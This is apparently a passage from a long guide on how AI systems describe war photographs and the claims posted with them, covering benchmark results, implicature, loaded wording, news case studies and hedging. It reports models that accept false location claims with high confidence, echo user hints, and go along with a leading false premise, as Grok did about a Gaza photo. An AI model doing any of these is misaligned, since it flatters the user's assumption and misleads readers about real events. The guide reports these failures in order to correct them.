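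Stronger models can also notice when a caption contradicts what a photograph shows. In *CLASH*, Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) paired ordinary photographs with captions that got one object or attribute wrong, then asked about that detail. One of the four possible answers stated that the information conflicted. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it more than 85% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini about 14%, and several open models almost never. Extra training raised one open model from 0% to 77%. But an answer that mentions a conflict hints that there may be one, and a false place or date often contradicts nothing visible, since a fire in Saudi Arabia can look just like a fire in Tel Aviv.

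Even a true hint can lead a model to rely less on the evidence in a picture. Zhang and Wang showed five models street pictures from 30 cities with the sentence "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place up to 6 km away. For the locations that the models were least able to place without a hint, the typical answer was as far from the truth as the hint was, as it would be if the models had repeated the hint. An answer that repeats the hint may count as accurate in a test, but it tells the user nothing new.

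Zhang and Wang also turned the question round and asked whether the picture came from within 150 metres of a named place. They measured how well each model separated true claims from false ones:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of true claims the model accepted, *F* is the share of false claims it accepted, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A score of 0 means the model accepted true and false claims equally often, and the researchers treated 1 as the threshold for usefully telling them apart. No model reached 1 when the named place was 150 to 300 metres from the camera. The best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.68, and its results imply that it accepted roughly four in five false claims at that distance.

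Across all distances up to 6 km, the models accepted 37.7% of false claims, and they gave 83.8% of those wrong answers a confidence of at least 0.8. They rejected nearly all claims when the researchers substituted a picture from another continent. A user who asks "Is this the market in the old town?" may therefore get a confident yes for a photograph of a street several blocks away, a distance that matters in disputes over who shelled what. The models differed greatly here too. Claude Opus 5 accepted only 13.1% of the false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones.

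### A procedure for pictures that come with claims

1. Describe the image without relying on the accompanying text. Quote legible signs and mention flags, landmarks and damage.
2. Attribute the text to whoever wrote it, as agencies do with pictures from outsiders: "The post says that this is Kharkiv."
3. Compare the text with the image and report any conflict, including the detail that creates it: "The post says that the attack happened at night, but the image shows daylight." If nothing conflicts, do not call the picture confirmation, since it may fit many other places equally well.
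4. Search before asserting a place or date that the supplied evidence does not establish. Look for copies of the same picture, the earliest publication and the photographer's or agency's record. If the search finds nothing, report that without concluding that the picture is new or fake.
5. Answer the question without accepting its premise. If the user asks which army bombed the building, first say whether any evidence shows a bombing.

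Describing the image first may not help a model name the right place. Zhang and Wang made three models fill in a checklist of visual evidence, such as architecture and lettering, before naming a place. The models filled it in, but their answers became no more accurate. The description is still worthwhile because it lets the reader see which parts of the answer come from the picture and which from the post.

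Permission to leave the place unknown probably matters more. When Zhang and Wang's form allowed it, 43.6% of responses declined to name a building, compared with 1.6% when the form required a name. A warning that the user might be wrong raised accuracy by about four points where the models could read the scene, but made no clear difference where they could not. So if the picture does not identify the place, better instructions are unlikely to produce a reliable location, and the model needs another source or has to leave the place unknown.

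A chatbot that has a search tool may not use it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) cites a test by *Wired* in which chatbots answered questions about the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Some gave wildly inaccurate answers, including "That didn't happen." Developers could make chatbots search automatically whenever a user asks where or when a news picture was taken.

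Leading questions, which take a claim for granted or push towards one answer, test the whole procedure. Suppose someone uploads the courtyard photograph from a post that says the army shelled the flats on May 3, and asks, "How many people did the shelling kill?" A good answer might be:

> The image shows a man kneeling beside a shape under a blanket. Another man stands behind him with a rifle. The upper floors of a block of flats have collapsed, and there is smoke. The post says the army shelled the building on May 3, but I searched and found no other report of that and no earlier copy of the image. I can't tell whether shelling damaged the building or whether anyone died.

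One of the users who asked Grok about the girl in Gaza asked a leading question, "is this picture from 2014", and in the same message asked whether the account that had posted it was a propagandist. Grok agreed that the picture was from 2014 and said that the post aligned with "propaganda tactics". AP's archive establishes the date, so a correct answer needed no hedging: "No. Abdel Kareem Hana took it in Gaza City on July 26, 2025, according to AP's archive."

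## Choosing words so that true sentences do not mislead

Suppose a describer writes of the courtyard photograph, "A man kneels beside a body after the strike," and the sentence is true, since an air strike did hit the area earlier and a dead person does lie under the blanket. Most readers will also conclude that the strike killed the person and that the kneeling man is a grieving relative, though the sentence states neither. Grice's account of conversation explains why readers draw these conclusions, and so which words a describer has to change.

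### How readers fill the gaps

Grice proposed that people treat conversation as a joint effort. Unless something suggests otherwise, a hearer assumes that the speaker is saying what the exchange needs at that point. A course handout, *Grice’s System*, lists the more specific expectations, which Grice called maxims:

- Quantity: say as much as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
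- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

If the literal words seem to fall short of a maxim, the hearer looks for a further belief that would make them adequate. For the courtyard sentence, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The writer put a man, a body and a strike into one short sentence. The writer is being relevant, so the three belong together.
2. A strike that had nothing to do with the body would not be worth mentioning, so the strike killed the person.
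3. If the man were a medic or a guard, an informative writer would have said so. He is probably there for the most familiar reason people kneel beside the dead, which is that he has lost a relative.
4. The writer could see that readers would think this and did nothing to stop them, so the writer means it or at least accepts it.

Grice himself included the alternative in the last step. His scheme covers speakers who are merely willing to let the hearer draw the conclusion, so it applies to a careless describer as well as a manipulative one.

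Readers rarely go through these steps consciously. Grice's theory also has rivals, such as relevance theory, which replaces his maxims with a principle of communicative efficiency, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under either theory, readers will connect facts that a writer puts side by side, so a describer does not need to choose between the theories.

The same reasoning can help a describer. In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less specific than the traveller needs, so the traveller infers that the speaker doesn't know the town and won't guess. Readers of "a man with a rifle" can likewise infer that the describer doesn't know whether he is a soldier. But readers who expect the describer to recognise soldiers may conclude that he is not one. Describing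 his clothes gives them better evidence.

Experiments on memory suggest that readers soon forget which details they inferred rather than read. In *Memory for the Pragmatic Implications of Sentences* (1977), William Brewer gave people sentences such as "The hungry python caught the mouse" and later prompted them to recall the wording. They often remembered that the python ate the mouse. In *Comprehension of Pragmatic Implications in Advertising* (1977), Richard Jackson Harris reported that people listening to invented commercials often treated implied claims as stated ones. Warning listeners about this reduced the mistake but did not eliminate it.

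These materials were short and artificial, so they give no error rate for descriptions of photographs. But they suggest that someone who reads the courtyard sentence may later tell a friend, in good faith, that according to the description, an air strike had killed the man's relative.

### Testing a suspected implicature

A writer can check whether a sentence implicates or presupposes something by adding a denial of it, because only an implicature can be withdrawn. eCampusOntario's *10.5 Pragmatics and the Cooperative Principle* contrasts "Marie has two cats, but (in fact) she has ten cats", which makes sense, with "Lou stopped smoking, but they didn't used to smoke", which does not.

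To test the courtyard sentence, the describer adds a denial of each belief to "A man kneels beside a body after the strike":

| Added denial | Does the result make sense? | Status of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| "but a bullet killed the person the next day" | Yes | The strike as the cause of death is an implicature |
| "but he is a medic who never met the dead person" | Yes | Kinship is an implicature |
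| "but he feels no grief" | Yes | Grief is an implicature |
| "but there was no strike" | No | The strike is a presupposition |
| "but the person is alive" | No | The sentence states that the person is dead |

The describer can block an implicature by adding a fact. If a caption identifies the man as a medic, including the word "medic" removes most of the suggestion of kinship. Added facts can't fix a false presupposition or a false statement, so the describer has to take out "strike" or "body". The courtyard photograph has no caption, so the describer has no further facts about the man and can usually remove implicatures only by rewording, too.

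Almost any belief passes the test, including ones that no reader would form. For example, "A man kneels beside a body after the strike, but it was not his birthday" makes sense. The describer therefore has to work out what readers are likely to conclude before testing those conclusions. Asking a few people who have not seen the picture is more reliable than guessing.

### Whether misleading is better than lying

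A developer might think a misleading description is still better than a false one, as many people do when judging human speakers. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) defines a lie roughly as knowingly saying something false in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true, but the speaker uses it to lead the audience to a false belief. In her invented example, the lie is "I'm an expert on statistics," and the misleading version is "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel."

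Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that, all else equal, misleading someone is morally no better than lying to them, except in certain very special contexts. A standard example is a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health the day before but knows he has since been killed. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true. The doctor has the same aim in both cases and the woman ends up with the same false belief, so if deceiving her is wrong, using the true sentence does not seem to make it less wrong.

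Saying that the misled person shares the responsibility for drawing the conclusion is a poor defence for a describer, because people normally understand language by drawing such conclusions.

Seana Shiffrin's reply is stronger. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts Saul's argument with Shiffrin's view that lying is distinctively wrong. For Shiffrin, people learn what is in one another's minds through sincere statements, and a liar damages the listener's ability to rely on those statements at all. Someone who only misleads leaves that ability intact. The dying woman could still ask, "Is he fine today?", and a doctor who refuses to lie would have to tell her the truth or decline to answer.

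Shiffrin's argument gives a good reason to make a model's explicit statements dependable above all, since users can then ask follow-up questions and trust the answers. It does not make misleading descriptions acceptable, because a reader who is already certain about the air strike has no reason to ask. People are also not very forgiving when they discover that someone has misled them. In research on "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead, more than half of the executives on a Harvard course admitted doing it in at least some of their negotiations, but people distrusted it as much as lying (Los Angeles Times, 2016).

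Both of Saul's definitions require an intention, which a language model may not have. A third category in her title, negligent falsehood, suits a model better. It covers false statements by speakers who failed to take proper care. True descriptions can also be negligent, so a developer can ask whether the system took reasonable care over what readers would conclude, without having to decide whether it meant to deceive them.

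### Order and verbs

Readers expect an orderly account, so they tend to assume that events happened in the order they are described, and then that the earlier events caused the later ones.

The description "After the collapse of the upper floors, a man kneels beside a shape under a blanket" is misleading. An AI system can repair it by writing "A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket. Behind him is a block of flats with collapsed upper floors."

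The misleading version is true, since the floors had already collapsed by the time of the photograph, but "after" makes the kneeling look like a response to the collapse. The repaired version uses "behind him" to describe where the building is in the scene. "As" and "while" can cause similar trouble. For example, "A man kneels as smoke rises from the ruins" suggests a connection between the smoke and his kneeling.

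Loaded verbs add a judgement to an action or a posture.

The description "A man with a rifle looms over another man, who is slumped beside a shape under a blanket" is misleading. A repaired version is "A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket. Another man stands behind him, holding a rifle."

"Looms" suggests a threat, and "slumped" suggests despair. The describer should use the plainest verb that fits the visible posture, which is not always the mildest. If a man is pointing a rifle at someone, "holding" is too weak.

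*Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, reports the best-known experiment on loaded verbs. Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, using a different verb for each group. Estimates averaged about 40 miles per hour with "smashed" and 32 with "contacted".

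In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of one accident. Fifty were then asked the speed question with the word "smashed", fifty were asked it with "hit", and fifty were not asked about speed. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked all of them whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those not asked about speed.

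Two-thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly, and the difference between the two verbs was nine students. Many later experiments have found that misleading information can change what witnesses report, but they support this general effect better than the exact influence of "smashed". The students had also seen the accident. Someone who relies on a description has no memory of the scene to check the verb against, so the verb could affect them more, though Loftus and Palmer did not test that.

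### Leaving out who did it

An agentless passive reports an action without saying who performed it.

The description "Someone was killed in the courtyard of a block of flats that was hit" is misleading. A repaired version is "There is a shape under a blanket in the courtyard of a block of flats. The building's upper floors have collapsed."

"Was killed" states that a person died and suggests that someone or something killed them. It looks neutral because it names no culprit, but it leaves readers to supply one, and in a war most already have one in mind. "Was hit" does the same for the building. The repaired version describes only the visible result.

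Leaving out who was responsible is right only while the describer doesn't know. Suppose the user supplies a report in which a city inquiry found that army shells brought down a building's upper floors. "The upper floors have collapsed" now makes the damage sound like a structural failure, and "the building was shelled" doesn't mention who fired the shells. Both sentences are true, but they shield the army from blame. A fair sentence would be "Army shells brought down the upper floors, according to a city inquiry."

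Wording can change how much readers blame someone, even when they know who was involved. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky tested this in *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (2010). People read about a diner who accidentally started a restaurant fire. One version said she had toppled a candle, and the other said the candle had toppled. Readers of the first version blamed her more and wanted her to pay about $250 more of the $1,500 damage, an increase of 36%.

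Another of their studies concerned the 2004 Super Bowl, where Justin Timberlake tore Janet Jackson's costume during a performance. Participants who read that he "ripped the costume" asked for fines 53% higher than those who read that the costume "ripped". The wording made a difference even when participants had watched the video, so showing readers a picture may not undo the effect of its description.

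All three studies in the paper found this effect, but they come from one laboratory and concern accidents. They also compared "she toppled" with "toppled", not with the passive "was toppled", which still implies that somebody did it. The result is therefore better evidence about "the building collapsed" than about "the building was hit". It shows why a describer should use the same grammar for both sides in a war. In "Rebels killed four people in the north, and four people died in the south", the rebels are blamed for the first deaths, while the others sound almost natural. If the describer knows that an army killed the people in the south, it should say so.

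### Articles, missing details and neighbouring sentences

The word "the" presupposes that something exists and that readers can tell which one the writer means.

The description "A man kneels beside the victim while the gunman stands behind him" is misleading. A repaired version is "A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket. Another man stands behind him with a rifle."

The misleading version uses "the" to refer to a victim and a gunman, as if readers already knew there had been a shooting. *Eyewitness Testimony* (Loftus and Zanni, 1975) reports the effect of this word on people who had watched a film of an accident. When asked about things that were not in the film, they were about twice as likely to report seeing them if the question mentioned "the broken headlight" rather than "a broken headlight". "The" is harmless once a description has introduced something visible, as in "a man" followed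 by "the man".

Selective detail is harder to detect, because every word in the description may be beyond criticism.

"A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket in front of a damaged block of flats" is a misleading description of a photograph in which another man stands behind him with a rifle. Mentioning the second man and his rifle repairs it.

No description can include everything. Van Miltenburg points out that a worker describing the Flickr30K picture of the police officers left out a big metal pole right in front of them. Nobody would draw a false conclusion from that omission. The describer should ask whether learning about a missing detail would change what the reader believes happened, as it clearly would with a rifle but usually not with a pole.

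Mentioning an absence can also mislead. People tend to remark on what departs from the norm, so when a description mentions that something is missing, readers infer that it was expected. Van Miltenburg's examples include "A boy is eating pie without utensils." In a picture of a family at lunch, "no weapons are visible" would make readers wonder why anyone had looked for weapons. In the courtyard, the rifle already gives readers a reason to wonder whether the kneeling man is armed, so "no weapon is visible on the kneeling man" is relevant information.

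Placing two statements together suggests a connection between them, as in the Reuters example of an ordinary bank customer pictured above a caption about fraud.

The description "A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket. The air force bombed the city on Tuesday night" is misleading. Deleting the second sentence fixes it.

The second sentence may be true and well sourced, but it would be irrelevant unless the bombing had something to do with the man or the shape. If the user asks for background, the model can put the bombing in a separate paragraph, give its source and say that the source does not mention this courtyard. Even then, some readers will connect the bombing to the courtyard, so a model should not add such background unasked.

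### The Al-Ahli headlines

On October 17, 2023, an explosion killed people who were sheltering at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. *The New York Times* changed its headline several times that afternoon. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) reconstructs the homepage from archived copies:

| New York time | Main headline | What it conveys about the cause |
|---|---|---|
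| 2:09 p.m. | "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say" | Israel attacked, according to a source named last |
| 4:01 p.m. | "At Least 500 Dead in Strike on Gaza Hospital, Palestinians Say" | Someone attacked the hospital |
| 4:28 p.m. | "Hundreds Dead in Blast at Gaza Hospital, Palestinians Say" | Something exploded |

The 4:01 headline no longer mentioned Israel but kept "strike on", which suggests that somebody aimed at the hospital. A second headline directly below it reported Israel's claim that a Palestinian rocket had misfired, in which case nobody had aimed at the hospital. "Blast" was the first word that fitted both accounts.

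From 2:09 until at least 4:01, a smaller line on the homepage said, without attribution, that "the deadly strike on the hospital" had come as President Biden was preparing to visit Israel. This was a worse problem than the headline's, because the headline credited the claim to Palestinian officials, while "the" presupposed part of it in the newspaper's own voice.

Six days later the *Times* acknowledged in an editors' note that its early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas, had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them, and had left readers with an incorrect impression. It did not say that the headline was false, and the headline wasn't, because Palestinian officials had said what it reported.

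The headline's defenders made that point at the time. The Forward's *Gaza hospital explosion poses questions about how to report to readers* recounts that when colleagues worried that the headline went too far, a senior editor replied, "We're attributing." But several friends of the Forward's reporter insisted that the *Times* had blamed Israel without attributing the claim to anyone. Yotam Ophir, a communications researcher, told the paper that most people would not distinguish a statement attributed to Hamas from an unattributed one. This evidence is limited, since it comes from a few friends and a general remark by Ophir, but the placement of the attribution probably contributed to the misreading. Readers reach "Palestinian Officials Say" only after a complete statement that Israel killed hundreds of people.

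A picture may have made this worse. The media critic Ira Stoll writes in *New York Times Editors' Note on Gaza Hospital Coverage* (2023) that the claim appeared with a misleading photograph of a bombed building that was not the hospital. The editors' note discusses the headline, the news alert and social media but does not mention a picture. If Stoll is right, readers had good reason to think the bombed building was the hospital, even if the photograph and the headline were both accurate. The photograph would also have misled them about the damage, since, according to The Forward, the explosion was in a parking lot, not the hospital building.

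Stoll thinks the note was too lenient on the newspaper. He objects that the paper's later coverage treated Hamas and the Israeli government as equally credible and kept stating as fact that hundreds had died. A more sympathetic critic would point out that the *Times* named its source, reported within minutes that Israel's military was checking, and changed the headline as more information arrived. They disagree partly about whether a newspaper is responsible only for what it states or also for what a hurried reader will believe. The second standard is the right one for a describer, and the first headline did not meet it.

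The BBC made a different mistake by inferring the cause from how the explosion looked. Its correspondent Jon Donnison told viewers that, given the size of the blast, "it is hard to see what else this could be" other than an Israeli air strike. Michigan Public's *News outlets backtrack on Gaza blast after relying on Hamas* (2023) reports that the BBC later called this speculation wrong.

Investigators needed far more than an impression of size. Human Rights Watch (2023) studied photographs, videos and satellite images, interviewed five witnesses and consulted experts. VOA's *HRW* (2023) reports that it concluded a misfired rocket was the likely cause. Airwars reports that most investigations reached a similar conclusion. Forensic Architecture, a research group that analyses images of attacks, disputes Israel's account. It calculated, for example, that fragments of a missile seen exploding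 about five kilometres up would have taken 31 seconds to fall, but the hospital blast came eight seconds after that explosion. This rules out that missile as the cause but doesn't establish who fired whatever hit the hospital.

None of this later evidence was available at 2:09 p.m., but a fair account was still possible:

> There has been an explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. Palestinian officials say that an Israeli strike caused it and killed hundreds of people. The Israeli military says it is checking.

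This version puts each source before its claim and uses the word "explosion," which neither side disputed. It would have been equally fair if investigators had later found Israel responsible.

### A malnourished child and a missing fact

On July 25, 2025, a photograph of a severely emaciated toddler in his mother's arms dominated the front page of the *New York Times*, with an article about starvation in Gaza. The caption identified him as Mohammed Zakaria al-Mutawaq, about 18 months old. JTA's *NY Times front-page image of emaciated Gaza toddler sparks backlash* quotes the caption as reporting that his mother "said he was born healthy but was recently diagnosed with severe malnutrition".

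Four days later the newspaper added an editors' note. It had learned from the hospital and medical records that Mohammed had earlier health problems, and removed his mother's statement that he was born healthy. The Times of Israel's *NY Times admits emaciated Gazan boy on front page* quotes the updated article, in which his doctor said the problems affected his brain and muscle development. In the update, the newspaper also reported that his health had deteriorated rapidly as food and medical care became harder to find, and that his clinic said he suffered from severe malnutrition. According to Worthy News' *New York Times Apologizes For Gaza Child Photo*, the newspaper wrote in the note that it would have put the information in the article and the caption had it known.

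Tani (2025), in *As the Gaza narrative shifts against Israel*, reports that the editors first considered a photograph of Youssef Matar, a child with cerebral palsy. They rejected it because the article said that many of the hungry children had no earlier health problems, and they feared the picture would cast doubt on this. They understood that readers take the main picture as a typical example of the article's subject. They then chose a photograph of Mohammed, apparently without knowing that it raised the same problem.

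The pro-Israel group HonestReporting argued that Mohammed was "not simply a victim of starvation" and that a health disorder had caused his condition. Critics also pointed out that his mother and brother did not look unusually thin in other pictures. In their view, leaving out the illness made a sick child into false evidence against Israel. Adam Rubenstein, a former opinion editor at the *Times*, called the note an admission that lack of food had not caused the malnutrition. The updated article does not support his claim, because it links the boy's decline to shortages of both food and care.

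Others thought the note conceded too much. Several *Times* journalists told Tani that it undermined important reporting, because a shortage of food and water can worsen many medical conditions. The New Arab's *NYT amends Gaza child starvation story but Israel's siege still to blame* (2025) cites UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, as saying the same about a child with an existing condition. On this view, a child whose illness makes him more vulnerable to hunger is a fair example of a hunger crisis.

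Both sides have a point, because the missing fact changes what the picture is evidence of. A clinic's diagnosis supports the claim that Mohammed was malnourished. His appearance alone does not show how much of his condition came from hunger, and it is weak evidence of how a previously healthy child would look under the same shortages. A caption that leaves out the illness encourages readers to attribute everything they see to lack of food, while one that mentions only the illness encourages them to think that food had nothing to do with it.

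The case also shows that naming a source does not always keep a true sentence from misleading. The caption correctly attributed "born healthy" to the boy's mother, but few readers would have doubted a mother's account of her child's health. A describer who has medical evidence that conflicts with such a statement misleads readers by repeating it without mentioning the evidence, even if the speaker is named.

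A model that has only the photograph can describe a woman holding a very thin toddler. It should not diagnose starvation or a muscle disorder. If it also has the updated article, it should include both facts, because leaving out either would change what readers conclude:

> A woman holds a very thin toddler. *The New York Times* identifies him as Mohammed Zakaria al-Mutawaq, photographed in Gaza in July 2025. His clinic said he was severely malnourished, and his doctor said he also had earlier health problems affecting his brain and muscles.

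Replacing "also" with "but" in the last sentence would suggest that the illness explains away the malnutrition, which neither the clinic nor the doctor said.

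## Deciding which unknowns to state and how to hedge

Any photograph leaves many questions open. The courtyard photograph doesn't show the kneeling man's name, the make of the rifle, what damaged the flats or what is under the blanket. Listing every gap would make the description unreadable, but readers would be left to fill the gaps themselves if it mentioned none of them.

### Which unknowns to state

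A describer should state an unknown when readers would otherwise assume an answer and the answer matters. Many readers will assume that the blanket covers a body, and it matters whether someone has died, so the description should say that the picture doesn't show what is under it. An answer also matters if a wrong one could change whom readers blame or whether they share the picture. The description needn't mention that the rifle's make is unknown, because few readers will assume anything about it.

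| Unknown in the courtyard photograph | What readers would probably assume | Does it matter? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is under the blanket | A body | Yes, it could mean a death | State it |
| What damaged the building | An attack | Yes, an attack has a culprit | State it |
| Why the armed man is there | He is guarding or threatening the other man | Yes, it could mean a crime | State it if there is room |
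| Where and when the scene took place | In a current war, recently | Yes, for anyone who might share or report it | State it in a chat; on a news page, the caption should cover it |
| How the kneeling man knew the dead person | They were related | Only if someone is dead | Leave it out |
| The make of the rifle | Nothing | Rarely | Leave it out |

Stating one unknown can discourage several assumptions. If a description says that the picture doesn't show what is under the blanket, readers have less reason to assume the kneeling man is a mourner, so it needn't discuss his family.

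A description should state an unknown without suggesting an answer. For example, "the image does not show what damaged the building" is better than "the image does not show whether a missile hit the building", which makes readers think of a missile. "Does not show" is also more accurate than "unknown", because investigators may have established the cause.

A describer with only one sentence could write:

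> A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket, and an armed man stands behind him. The upper floors of a nearby block of flats have collapsed. The image does not show what caused the collapse.

The word "shape" has to convey the doubt about the blanket here. Alt text, the short description that a screen reader reads aloud in place of an image, can use clipped sentences to fit in more:

> A man is kneeling by a shape under a blanket, and what the blanket covers is not visible. A man with a rifle is behind him. The upper floors of some flats have collapsed, but the photograph doesn't show the cause. There is also smoke.

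A chat reply has room for the remaining unknowns and a way to resolve them:

> A man kneels beside a shape under a blanket in the courtyard of a block of flats. Another man stands behind him, holding a rifle. The building's upper floors have collapsed, and there is smoke. The image doesn't show what is under the blanket, what damaged the building or why the armed man is there. It came without a place or date. If you send me the page where you found it, I can compare the caption with the image.

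If the user had asked whether anyone died, the reply should begin with the blanket.

Models rarely point out missing information without prompting. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested language models on questions that left out whom or what they were about. Of the 471 answers the models attempted, only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the missing context first. "What happened here?" is a similar question when asked about an uncaptioned war photograph, so a developer can't count on a model to mention that it doesn't know where or when the photograph was taken.

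### A hedge or a more general claim

When a describer suspects a missile strike, it can hedge ("possibly a missile strike") or make a more general claim ("heavy damage"). The general claim is usually better because it is true whether a missile, a shell or a gas main caused the damage, while the hedge mentions only the missile.

A hedge also often fails to show which part of a claim is doubtful. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives the example "probably March 10, 1879" for Albert Einstein's date of birth. A reader can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain. If a model's answers agree on the year but not on the day and month, "1879" gives only the reliable part. "An army missile probably hit the flats on Tuesday" has the same fault, since the army, the missile and the day are all in doubt.

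Making a claim more general also preserves information that deletion would lose. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, tested a way to automate this. A language model splits its answer into single claims and rates its confidence in each. For every doubtful claim, it writes several less specific versions and keeps the most specific one that passes a confidence threshold. It then combines the claims it kept into a new text. Across five models and two sets of factual questions, this gave a better balance between accuracy and detail than deleting the doubtful claims. Goren and colleagues tested text answers, not descriptions of photographs, but the steps closely match those for sorting a draft claim by claim.

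They illustrate the benefit with a mistake by Google's chatbot Bard, which said in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without the words "very first", the sentence would have been true and still informative.

### Choosing how specific to be

In 2012, the computer vision paper *Hedging Your Bets*, by Deng, Krause and colleagues, presented a system that labelled pictures using a hierarchy of categories. If it couldn't tell which animal a picture showed, it could answer "mammal" instead of guessing "kangaroo". Because always answering "entity", the broadest label, would have been perfectly accurate but useless, the researchers rewarded correct answers according to how many possibilities they ruled out. With four equally likely categories (bird, dog, car and boat), a correct "dog" earns 2 bits of information, "animal" earns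 1 and "entity" earns 0.

A describer can compare wordings in the same way:

$$\text{value} = \text{gain} \times p - \text{cost} \times (1 - p)$$

One rule is to choose the wording with the highest value of gain × *p* − harm × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the wording is correct, gain is how much a correct statement helps the reader, and harm is the damage a wrong one does. Deng and colleagues chose the label with the highest value of (gain + λ) × *p*, where λ sets how much accuracy matters. The two rules rank the options identically when λ equals the harm, because the first value can be rewritten as (gain + harm) × *p* − harm, and the final term is the same for every option.

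Suppose a model is considering three wordings for a ruined building. The numbers are invented.

| Wording | *p* | Gain | Value at error cost 10 | Value at error cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Missile strike" | 0.55 | 3 | −2.85 | 1.20 |
| "Explosion" | 0.80 | 2 | −0.40 | 1.40 |
| "Heavy damage" | 0.99 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

When the penalty for a mistake is 10, "missile strike" scores 3 × 0.55 − 10 × 0.45 = −2.85. "Heavy damage" is the best wording at that penalty, and "explosion" is best at a penalty of 1. The evidence is the same in both columns, so the right level of detail depends on what a mistake would do as well as on the picture. A penalty of 10 might suit alt text for the public, who can't check it. A penalty of 1 might suit search labels in an archive where an investigator will open every image before relying on it.

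Saying nothing has a value of 0, which is better than either "missile strike" or "explosion" when the penalty for a mistake is 10. "Explosion" becomes the best wording only when the penalty falls below about 3.2, and "missile strike" only when it falls below 0.2. A 55% chance of being right therefore justifies naming a missile only if mistakes hardly matter.

Developers who struggle to decide how heavily to penalise errors can set an accuracy target instead. Deng and colleagues specified how often the system had to be right, and their algorithm searched for the λ that achieved it. With 1,000 categories and a target of 90%, the system named the exact category for 28% of pictures, gave an intermediate label for 55% and fell back on "entity" for 17%. Modern models recognise far more, but the trade-off between accuracy and specificity remains.

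One weakness of the formula for war photographs is that it applies the same penalty to every error, even though wrongly reporting a missile strike, unlike wrongly reporting heavy damage, can implicate an army. A developer can fix this by giving each wording its own penalty.

More seriously, *p* can be high for reasons unrelated to the picture. In a city where missiles cause nearly all such damage, a model might reasonably set *p* for "missile strike" at 0.97. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong claim, the value rises to 2.61, well above that of "heavy damage", though the image contains no sign of a missile. A description that followed the formula would present a fact about the city as something visible in the photograph. The describer should therefore sort claims into visible, inferred and attributed before using the formula, and compare only wordings that the image or a source supports. If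 the user wants to know the likely cause, the model can separately state what usually causes such damage in the city and cite its source.

Finally, the model's own expressions of confidence are a poor guide to *p*. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the absence of a hedge was little reassurance. Asking a vision-language model for a numerical confidence rating may not help much. When *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the reasoning that led to a model's ratings, the model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed in about 64 to 73% of cases. After training intended to make the ratings more accurate, the figure was 70 to 79%, so the ratings became, if anything, less connected to the reasoning. Developers would do better to measure how often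 the model is right about pictures for which investigators have established the cause of what is shown.

### When and how to hedge

A hedge is better than a general claim when readers need to know about a possibility even if it is unlikely. Someone clearing a courtyard might ask a model about an object in the rubble. The answer "A metal object" is almost certainly true but could get the person killed. A much better answer is "A metal object with fins at one end, possibly an unexploded mortar round. Keep away from it." The formula gives this warning a value of 9.2 if its gain is 50, its *p* is only 0.2 and the loss from an error is 1.

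The describer should attach the hedge to the doubtful word and give the visible reason for the suspicion, as "with fins at one end" does. Most hedges in descriptions of war photographs have no such justification:

| Hedged wording | What is wrong with it | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Possibly a missile caused the damage" | The missile is the only cause readers hear about | "The image does not show what caused the damage" |
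| "The victim may be a civilian" | The hedge leaves "victim" untouched | "There is a shape under a blanket" |
| "The man seems to be a soldier" | Readers can't tell what the guess is based on | "A man in camouflage is holding a rifle" |
| "A man appears to be kneeling" | It casts doubt on something plainly visible | "A man is kneeling" |

Making every description general doesn't solve the problem either. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which proposes a method for limiting the detail in AI answers, warns that developers could misuse such methods to make weak systems look trustworthy by keeping their answers vague. A description like "people outdoors near a building" will hardly ever be wrong, so a developer who reports how often descriptions are correct should also report how much detail they contain.

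### How blind readers respond to uncertainty

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) studied how blind people judged automatic captions, which were then usually a single sentence. Six blind Twitter users went through 14 tweets captioned by Microsoft's software, and four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned the participants that this would happen and explained what phrases such as "I'm not really sure" meant.

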